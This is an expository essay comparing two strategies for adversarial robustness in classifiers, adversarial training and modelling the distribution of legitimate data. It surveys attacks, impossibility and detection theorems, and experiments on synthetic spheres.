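# Modelling legitimate data or moving the decision boundary: two strategies for adversarial robustness

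## Two ways to make a classifier robust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by what they show, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or chatbot requests into safe and unsafe ones. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. They do well on inputs that resemble those examples, but an attacker can often make them fail by changing an input too slightly for anyone else to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such deliberate changes.

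Engineers have used two strategies to make classifiers robust to attacks. One is to train the classifier on attacks, which moves its decision boundary, the surface in input space where its answer changes. The other is to model the probability distribution of legitimate data, meaning normal, unattacked inputs, and to distrust whatever falls outside it. Builders of early spam filters and intrusion detectors tried this second strategy, and researchers have returned to it for language models. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety filter should learn what acceptable requests look like instead of keeping a catalogue of harmful ones, because an attacker only has to find a harmful request that the catalogue lacks. Whether modelling legitimate data makes a classifier more robust depends on what the attacker can do and how well the model fits the data, and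 both need exact definitions.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input x and a distance measure D, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers keep it small enough that the change cannot plausibly alter the true class, so they can attribute any change in the answer to the classifier.

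The distance is usually one of three norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an L∞ budget of 0.031 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 lets every pixel shift at once by about 8 of 256 brightness steps. L2 is straight-line distance. L0 counts how many of the numbers changed, which suits yes-or-no features such as whether a word occurs. Robustness in one norm transfers poorly to the others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited protection when the attacker's budget is in a different norm.

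Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation of why changes this small do harm. It needs only a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the change is still ε, but its effect grows with n, and images have thousands of numbers. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

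For deep networks the attacker needs a search. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the answers depart from the true labels. The attacker uses the same calculus to adjust the input so that the loss rises. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the loss L fastest, given the true label y. The step size is α, and Π puts the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also used the method for defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), with a min-max objective that seeks the weights with the lowest loss under the worst allowed change. This procedure, called adversarial training, generates new attacked inputs as the model learns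 and trains the model on them.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see answers. Carlini and colleagues insist on the white-box assumption, following the rule in cryptography that a mechanism should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which the attacker tailors to the particular defence. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it.

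Gradient masking can make a defence look far more robust than it is, because it hinders the attack's search for adversarial examples without removing them. Suppose a defence applies a random transformation t to each input before it reaches the classifier f. The gradient for one draw of t is a poor guide to the next, so the search moves erratically. An informed attacker can make the search work again by averaging gradients over many draws, using the identity ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]. If the defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient and leaves the defence itself unchanged. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Their warning signs include a one-step attack that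 outperforms a many-step one and an attack that sometimes fails even when it can change the input without limit.

### Modelling the answer and modelling the data

An ordinary neural classifier is discriminative: it estimates p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the input x. As Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, puts it, such a classifier is in fact modelling the decision boundary. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and reaches its answer by Bayes' rule:

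p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the overall probability density of the input, summed over the classes. The density a model assigns to an input is called the input's likelihood. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) points out that p(x) cancels from a standard discriminative model, so the model's output carries no information about whether x lies near the data. A generative classifier computes that information while classifying x.

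A model of the data can also be used for detection or purification. A one-class detector needs no examples of attacks, because it learns from legitimate data and flags whatever deviates from it. Purification uses a function g to make the input resemble legitimate data before passing it to an ordinary classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). Li and colleagues combined two designs by giving their generative classifiers a detector that rejects an input when −log p(x) exceeds a threshold set from the training data. The classifier and detector share a model, which they consider an advantage over purification, because a separately trained purifier may represent the data differently from the classifier and so leave unchanged the inputs that fool the classifier.

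All of these need a model of p(x) or p(x|y), which is hard to build for images. A density must integrate to one over every possible input, and nobody can compute that integral directly for a general network with thousands of inputs. Two families of models that avoid this problem appear repeatedly in the robustness literature.

A variational autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that turns an input into a probability distribution over short codes and a decoder that turns codes back into inputs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that deviate from a simple bell-shaped distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this works because the reward minus the penalty is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, log p(x). The bound is loose where the encoder approximates the true distribution of codes badly.

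A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) defines a forward process in which each step shrinks the input slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, xₜ = √(1−βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · noise, until nothing of the original remains. A network learns the reverse steps, which turn pure noise into new samples. A defender can use the same network as a generative classifier, by checking which class label helps it most in removing noise, or as a purifier, by adding enough noise to an attacked input to mask the perturbation and then denoising the result. The model's likelihood is also usually available only as a bound.

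### The case for modelling legitimate data

The argument has four premises.

1. Training penalises errors on the training examples only, so it leaves the decision boundary unconstrained where there is no data.
2. Attackers choose their inputs, and they go to those empty regions.
3. Training on attacks repairs the boundary only around the places that the training attacks reached.
4. A model of legitimate data has an answer everywhere: it gives every possible input a likelihood, and a low likelihood is a reason for distrust even where nobody has yet seen an attack.

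If all four hold, a defence built on a model of the data, unlike adversarial training, should stop attacks its designers never imagined.

There is good evidence that decision boundaries are unconstrained away from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. It gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35% of cases, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing only on naturally occurring data. According to a commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the statistical reason is that theorems tying a fitted model to the truth rely on having many data points close to the input, and inputs away from the data have none.

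The idea that attackers go to the empty regions is a conjecture. Li and colleagues call it the "off-manifold" conjecture, after the manifold, the thin region of input space that natural data occupies. Ganguly and colleagues treat it as nearly a necessity for language models, saying that a hostile prompt must deviate from typical language to exploit a weakness. This seems too strong, because although a garbled string of symbols does deviate, a harmful request can be worded normally.

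An experiment in the 2014 paper gives some evidence that training on attacks makes only local repairs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, then found that noise plus a single gradient step fooled it again. Another commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes more generally that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms". But plain noise is a weak training attack, so this failure is to be expected. The experiment does not settle what happens when the training attacks are as strong as the later ones.

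The same paper also tested a radial basis function network, a simple model that doesn't give a confident answer everywhere because its confidence falls with distance from a central point. Under attack it got 55.4% of digits wrong, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. A system that abstains when confidence is low would have avoided most of these errors. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deep versions tested in the paper either fitted the training data badly or lost their resistance to attack.

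### The case against

The opposing case attacks the relevance of the argument as well as its premises.

1. Only errors near real inputs matter. Under the standard definition the attacker starts from a natural input and may move it by at most ε. What a classifier makes of random noise is then beside the point. Adversarial training samples precisely the region the attacker can reach, and, as Mądry and colleagues stress, if the loss is small for every allowed change then no allowed attack succeeds.
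2. Densities are hard to learn. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", and the distribution of all photographs of dogs is a far more general problem than telling dogs from cats. A badly fitted density may also be worse than none: Ganguly and colleagues, though they favour the strategy, concede that in high dimensions density models can give high likelihood to inputs unlike anything in the training data.
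3. Attackers can imitate legitimate data. If a defence rejects improbable inputs, an adaptive attacker searches among the probable ones. Athalye and colleagues describe how: find a function h whose every output already lies on the data manifold as the defence understands it, and run the search over the inputs to h.

The restriction to small changes is a convention, as its own advocates acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" and mention malware, whose author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. The objection is strong for photographs with a tiny L∞ budget but much weaker for text and software.

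The difficulty of learning densities has lowered the accuracy of generative classifiers. Li and colleagues report that their fully generative classifiers got fewer than half of the clean images right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, whereas Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network to 95%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough by itself to make a model robust, after their attack raised a generative digit classifier's error from 0.88% to 97.5%. They left open that some other form of generative training might help.

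There is evidence that attacked inputs need not fall outside the legitimate data in any meaningful sense. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class but that people fail to notice. They trained a network only on attacked images with the wrong labels. For example, they perturbed images of birds until a classifier called them bicycles, then labelled them "bicycle", and did the reverse with bicycles. The network then did well on ordinary photographs, which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless. A faithful model of the legitimate data would contain those same patterns, so it might detect little unusual in an attacked image.

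The strategies also overlap more than the dispute implies. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023) describes adversarial training as making a classifier more "aware" of the distribution of its inputs. If so, moving the boundary by training on enough attacks is partly an indirect way of learning that distribution.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single number x describes each input. Legitimate inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, malicious ones follow N(4,1), and both are equally common. The best boundary is halfway between the means, at x = 2. A system that accepts anything below it and stops anything above it mistakenly stops 2.3% of legitimate inputs. A one-class detector, which knows only the legitimate distribution, might instead use a density test that accepts an input when |x| ≤ 3, which is the same as requiring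 a minimum likelihood. This test mistakenly stops 0.3% of legitimate inputs.

An attack at −6 lies far on the legitimate side of the boundary, so the boundary lets it through, but the density test stops it because no normal input looks like that. An attack at 1.5 passes both tests. A defender who has seen it may move the boundary to 1, which catches it but still misses the attack at −6 and raises the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 15.9%. An input at 2.5 passes the density test because legitimate inputs sometimes reach that value, but the original boundary at 2 stops it because malicious inputs do so much more often.

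| Defence | Input at −6 | Input at 1.5 | Input at 2.5 | False alarms | Ordinary malicious inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 2 | accepted | accepted | stopped | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Boundary at 1 | accepted | stopped | stopped | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Density test (−3 to 3) | stopped | accepted | accepted | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Boundary at 2 and density test | stopped | accepted | stopped | 2.4% | 2.3% |

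Using both tests adds almost no false alarms and blocks every input below −3. How much that helps depends on how far the attacker can change an input. Starting from a typical malicious input at 4, he needs a change of a little over 2 to cross the boundary, but more than 7 to get below −3. If he can't make the larger change, the density test adds nothing against him, and the objection that only errors near real inputs matter is correct. The test adds a good deal against an attacker who can choose any input.

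The example understates what adversarial training can do. A flexible classifier trained on attacks at −6 would add a boundary somewhere on the left, so the gap can be repaired once somebody has found it. But covering every direction is easier in the example than in practice, because a line has only two. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the empty regions around the data extend in far more directions than any set of training attacks can cover.

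Replacing the boundary with a generative classifier changes nothing here. With the true densities, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is malicious as 1/(1 + e^(8−4x)), which passes one half at exactly x = 2. Logistic regression, the standard discriminative method for such a problem, approaches the same curve with enough data. At x = −6, the formula favours "legitimate" by odds of about 80 trillion to one. Both densities are tiny there, but the legitimate one is far larger, and Bayes' rule depends only on their ratio.

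The same thing can happen in real systems. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a generative text classifier that masks parts of a prompt and checks which label, "safe" or "unsafe", better helps a language model restore them. They note that training on this comparison alone allows both labels to give the text a low likelihood, as long as the correct label gives the higher one, so they add a term to the training objective to counteract this. They also cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a test on the ratio of the true likelihoods catches as many malicious inputs as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The lemma assumes that malicious inputs come from the modelled distribution, which is not the case when an attacker deliberately picks −6 instead of drawing from N(4,1).

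Any gain from modelling the data must therefore come either from rejecting unlikely inputs, which Bayes' rule does not do by itself, or from differences in what the two kinds of model learn from finite data. Ng and Jordan (2001) found such differences in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, which compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier that treats each feature as independent within a class. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. Under certain conditions, however, the number of examples naive Bayes needs to get close to its own final error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs may grow linearly. Consistent with this, in experiments on 15 datasets, naive Bayes was often ahead with few examples and logistic regression caught up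 with more. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, later questioned whether two such distinct regimes exist, based on further experiments and simulations.

Results for modern networks are also mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones on all five datasets when the inputs shifted away from the training data, and significantly better on three even without a shift. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) found that discriminative models were still ahead overall on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on several of its variants. However, the generative classifiers beat ResNets, a common family of discriminative networks, on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. On sketches, one diffusion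 classifier outperformed all but one of the discriminative models, but two generative classifiers of other types had no such advantage. This suggests that the diffusion classifier benefited from training to remove noise, not from modelling p(x|y) itself. These tests used naturally unusual inputs, without an attacker searching for the classifier's errors.

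## What has been proved about any classifier and any model of the data

A defence built on a model of the data may fail because the strategy is wrong or because the model is bad, and experiments can rarely separate the two. Proofs can, by assuming a perfect model, so that the defender knows exactly how legitimate inputs arise. Some theorems show that a defender with such a model and unlimited computing power can build a classifier that resists small changes to its inputs, and others show that he cannot. The result depends on how the data is spread through the input space.

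### A limit for data from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g produces all images. It turns a code z, a list of d independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, into an image g(z), much as trained image generators do. The central assumption is that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the code by a distance r moves the image by at most L · r, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

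The theorem holds for any classifier f, even one whose designer knows g perfectly. The proof goes as follows.

1. By sorting images, the classifier also sorts codes: a code belongs to class i if f puts its image in class i.
2. If no class has more than half of the probability, the codes outside class i have a probability of at least one half.
3. A set that large lies close to almost every code. Write Φ(a) for the chance that a number from the standard bell curve falls below a. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set has probability Φ(a), then the codes within distance r of it have probability at least Φ(a + r). For a set with probability one half, a = 0, so the codes within distance 2 of it have probability at least Φ(2), or 97.7%.
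4. Most codes in class i therefore have a code of another class close by.
5. Since g stretches distances by at most L, most images in class i have an image close by that f classifies differently.

The share of images whose answer an attacker can change with a perturbation of size η or less is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%, and the exact expression it comes from gives 95% for two equally common classes. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If we rescale the images to be as long on average as the codes, their length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

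This weakens the case for modelling the data, because the altered image is also an output of g, so a detector that flags only what g cannot produce would miss it. Replacing a discriminative classifier with a generative one would not help much either. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, the share of images on which a single perturbation is guaranteed to change both answers is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier. For classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, the guaranteed share at η = 2L is still 73%.

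But "any classifier" includes human vision, and even the true labels. If the true label changes within a distance of 2L, a classifier that changes its answer may well be right. So either tiny changes can alter what a picture really shows, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with long codes. Fawzi and colleagues accept this, and conclude that if people are hard to fool, such a generator is the wrong model of natural images. We may therefore learn more from the theorem about generators than about classifiers.

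### What a perfect purifier would achieve

This proof assumes that the attacker stays on the data manifold, but real attackers don't have to. Fawzi and colleagues therefore define two distances for each image. In-distribution robustness is the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer and produces another output of g. Unconstrained robustness is the smallest change of any kind that alters the answer, so it is never larger than in-distribution robustness.

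A classifier's unconstrained robustness can be much lower than its in-distribution robustness, but a perfect model g of the data can raise it to at least half the in-distribution value. Ideal purification replaces each input with the nearest output of g and classifies that instead. Suppose an attacker moves a legitimate image by a distance s. The original image is itself an output of g, so the output nearest to the attacked image is at most s from it and at most 2s from the original. If the answer changes, 2s must be at least the original classifier's in-distribution robustness, so s must be at least half of it. Purification leaves accuracy on legitimate images unchanged.

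Fawzi and colleagues compared real classifiers with the limit by training a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and attacking several networks. The table gives the size of change, as a percentage of an image's length, that is enough for an attack to succeed on a quarter of the images.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Limit for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 3.9% | 16.0% | – |
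| In-distribution robustness | 0.59% | 0.83% | 10% |
| Unconstrained robustness | 0.02% | 0.20% | 10% |

Adversarial training raised unconstrained robustness tenfold but in-distribution robustness only 1.4 times, so it mostly repaired the classifier's behaviour off the manifold. A perfect purifier in front of the ordinary network would have done slightly better, guaranteeing half of 0.59%, or about 0.3%, with the clean error still at 3.9%. However, this is a very favourable case, because it assumes that the images really come from g and that the search for the nearest output is exact, which is hard to achieve for a deep generator. The 0.59% also comes from an attack, and a stronger attack could lower it.

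Both networks are far below the limit of 10%. The gap was similar on photographs of house numbers, where the limit was 36% and the best network reached 1.4%. Much better classifiers may be possible, or the limit may be loose. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that it is loose in image space, where they had to estimate the generator's smoothness conservatively. When they measured changes to the codes instead, which needs no such estimate, the limit on house numbers was only about two and a half times what the best network achieved. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to generators with a separate map for each class. It reports that the original version was even less informative on handwritten digits, where, with the paper's estimate of L, it set no limit for L2 budgets below 3.0.

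### Why rejecting attacked inputs is not much easier

A defender can try to reject attacked inputs instead of classifying them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in the distance an attacker may move an input, if computing time is unlimited. Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject inputs. It is robust at distance ε for an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of x. He shows how to turn any such detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2.

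1. Run the detector on the input x̂ that arrives. If the detector accepts x̂, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector does accept, and use the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search must succeed, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The point it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and hence within ε of x. The detector never accepts a wrong label that close to x, so the answer is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect α errors can correct α/2.

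The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects legitimate inputs that lie close to the decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean data may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

The theorem holds however the detector works, so it covers likelihood thresholds and one-class detectors too. Its weak point is the search in step 2, which nobody can carry out reliably for a deep network. A good detector might therefore exist without a corresponding practical classifier. Tramèr replies that his construction uses no additional training data, and that the bottleneck seems to be data. Adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but lack robustness on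 new ones. This judgement about current methods could turn out to be wrong, but it makes the theorem a useful check on published claims.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, when the best available had 30%. The 12 also include Li and colleagues' generative classifiers with a rejection threshold, whose results implied at least 80% robust accuracy where the best classifier had 44%. For one detector tested on handwritten digits, the claimed budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another. Most of the 14 evaluations had used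 fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones, and later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

So a claim that rejection solves the problem deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have solved robust classification. Doubling the budget is still useful, though. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. The reverse construction would turn it into a slow detector that keeps 79% at 8/255. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, practical detectors already come close to doubling the budget. One had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best comparable classifier had 39% at 4/255.

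The proof also needs a budget measured by a true distance, because it adds two steps of ε/2 to get one of ε. It does not cover an attacker who may submit any input, which is the case where the density test in the one-dimensional example was most useful. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) drops the budget. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender both answers them and flags suspicious ones. A successful attack has to get wrong answers while keeping the rate of flags normal. Inputs from outside the data distribution may easily get wrong answers, but the defender can flag them.

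It has been proved that, for every classification task learnable with limited computation, either some defence withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's computing power, or a single attack defeats every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's. Tasks of both kinds have been constructed. One is simple enough to defend, and another can be attacked because it uses public-key encryption to hide the right answers from the defender. The theorem does not establish which kind of task classifying photographs or emails is.

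### Data in small, separate regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the assumptions of the impossibility theorems must fail for photographs, because people classify photographs quite robustly. They ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist.

Their first theorem shows that robustness requires nearly all the data of at least one class to fit into a tiny volume. An input is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, so the safe inputs are those left after we trim a layer of thickness ε from the region's edge. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. If the input space is a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, trimming leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image,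 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion.

A tiny volume is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same one, so the second theorem also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that contains all but a share δ of its data, and that at most a share γ of its data lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then there is a classifier that errs on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attack at budget ε. It assigns to class k every point within ε of Sₖ, except points that are also within ε of another class's set.

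Advocates of modelling legitimate data would hope for this result, because the classifier is built directly from a description of where the data lies. The result also follows from Tramèr's construction. A detector that accepts only inputs in the sets Sₖ is robust at distances up to the gap of 2ε, because no change smaller than the gap can move an input from one set to another. Turning the detector into a classifier halves this distance to ε. The ideal purifier's robust distance is halved for the same reason.

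Pal and colleagues give an example in which an earlier impossibility theorem by Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier. The data lies on the surface of a sphere. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs, but the bound falls as the maximum density rises, and here the density has no maximum. A flat cut around P is quite robust. Distances from P are evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1 in the first class, so an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of that class across the cut.

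*Concave Certificates* (2026) later sharpened the condition to one that is both necessary and sufficient for a classifier to be robust on a finite set of examples. But the new condition refers to the classifier's own decision regions, so it cannot be used to determine in advance whether a dataset allows a robust classifier.

### Which assumptions fit natural images

"Concentration" has two nearly opposite meanings in the literature. In the impossibility proofs, concentration of measure means that almost every point is close to any set that holds half of the probability, which is typical of data spread evenly over many dimensions. Pal and colleagues use the word for data packed into a small volume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls packed data "localized" to avoid the confusion, and measures how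 localized real images are.

They shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to several resolutions. For each class, they computed the volume of the smallest box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more localized class. The average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and the other two collections showed the same trend.

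With values like these, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues begins to guarantee adversarial examples only when the mean squared change per pixel exceeds roughly λ/π. At λ = 0.80, that means changing a typical pixel by half of the full range from black to white. The estimate of λ may be wrong, however. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers used flips, rotations, crops and similar edits to expand each class to at least 30,000 images, starting from only 300 originals per class for the seeds. Edited copies may well fill less space than that many new photographs would. Still, the error would have to be enormous for the theorem to apply to perturbations too small to see.

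Other measurements agree. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to estimate concentration of measure from samples, because it was unclear whether the impossibility theorems applied to images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses a more accurate estimator and concludes that concentration of measure is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image benchmarks it covers.

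Separation between classes is harder to check, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider checking it generally intractable for real images. Pal and colleagues argue informally that the classes must be well apart, because a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat. This is plausible for the tiny changes allowed in standard tests, but it relies on human judgement as the proof that a robust classifier exists. It is much less plausible for text, where a single word can turn an acceptable request into a harmful one.

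The smooth-generator assumption fits poorly when the classes are separate. Codes drawn from a bell curve fill their space without gaps, so a smooth generator must produce in-between images as the code moves from one class to another. Suppose two equally common classes lie 2ε apart and only one image in a thousand falls between them. By the isoperimetric inequality, the generator must then cross the gap within a distance of about 0.0025 in code space, which makes L at least 800ε. The theorem's guarantee at η = 2L then concerns changes at least 1,600 times the budget. Fawzi and colleagues anticipate this when they suggest that realistic models of images should have short codes and be non-smooth, for instance with a separate generator for each class.

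For natural images and small perturbations, the favourable assumptions thus look closer to the truth than those of the impossibility theorems. But real classifiers are still not robust. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose, even though the classes became more localized. For an adversarially trained classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, the mean squared change that defeated 90% of test images fell almost sixfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Part of this fall comes from the choice of measure. The larger image has 39 times as many numbers, so the total L2 length of the change grew about 2.6 times, although it shrank relative to the image's own L2 length.

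A robust classifier may therefore exist but be hard to find. Pal and colleagues prove existence without giving a general method, and point out that the set of all dog pictures may be so complicated that finding a good description of it is computationally hard. Other theorists have constructed artificial distributions for which learning a robust classifier is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A few theorems do concern trained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, cites proofs that trained networks of depth two have adversarial examples.

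A theorem about every classifier applies equally to an adversarially trained network and a generative one, so it can bound what both might achieve but cannot show that either is better. The positive theorems do not favour modelling the data either. The robust classifier of Pal and colleagues amounts to a well-placed decision boundary, and sufficiently thorough adversarial training might find the same boundary without estimating a density. Experiments are needed to show which strategy gets closer to it with a real network and 50,000 training images.

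## Experiments on artificial data whose distribution is known

With artificial data, researchers choose the distribution from which they draw the training and test inputs, so they can compute the optimal classifier. If the classes are equally common, this classifier picks the class with the higher density at the input. Researchers can then test whether small changes that fool a trained network also fool the optimal classifier, which would mean that the vulnerability comes from the data rather than from the way the network learned. When an attack fools a network trained on photographs, nobody can say whether a better classifier would have resisted it, because the exact distribution is unknown.

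Researchers can also check whether an attacked input could have come from the distribution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a classifier that is right about all legitimate data can still have adversarial examples wherever the input space contains no such data. If the classifier makes mistakes on legitimate data, it may also have adversarial examples within the distribution, where a defence that rejects unlikely inputs cannot catch them.

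### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to tell which of two spheres a random point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so measuring the distance to the centre solves the task perfectly. An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

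They then attacked the network using only points on the spheres. After every gradient step they moved the point back to its original radius, so it stayed on its sphere and kept its true class. The search still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25. Since the data is spread evenly over each sphere, these errors are as likely as any other point there, and no density test could reject them.

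Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres.

1. Suppose a share μ of the sphere is misclassified. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they all lie in one cap around a pole.
2. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. Most points are therefore close to the equator, and the cap begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier.
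3. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, whatever the classifier.

With n = 500, the average distance can be at most about 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 at one error in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit for their error rates, so on this data a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

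The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier can be simple to describe. One of the three designs squares its hidden values, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the coefficients were outside the range that a perfect boundary allows. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on random points, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't. Even when training began from a perfect boundary, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because the usual loss depends mainly on average confidence and little on the worst case. The vulnerability therefore comes from the learning, although the geometry makes small mistakes serious.

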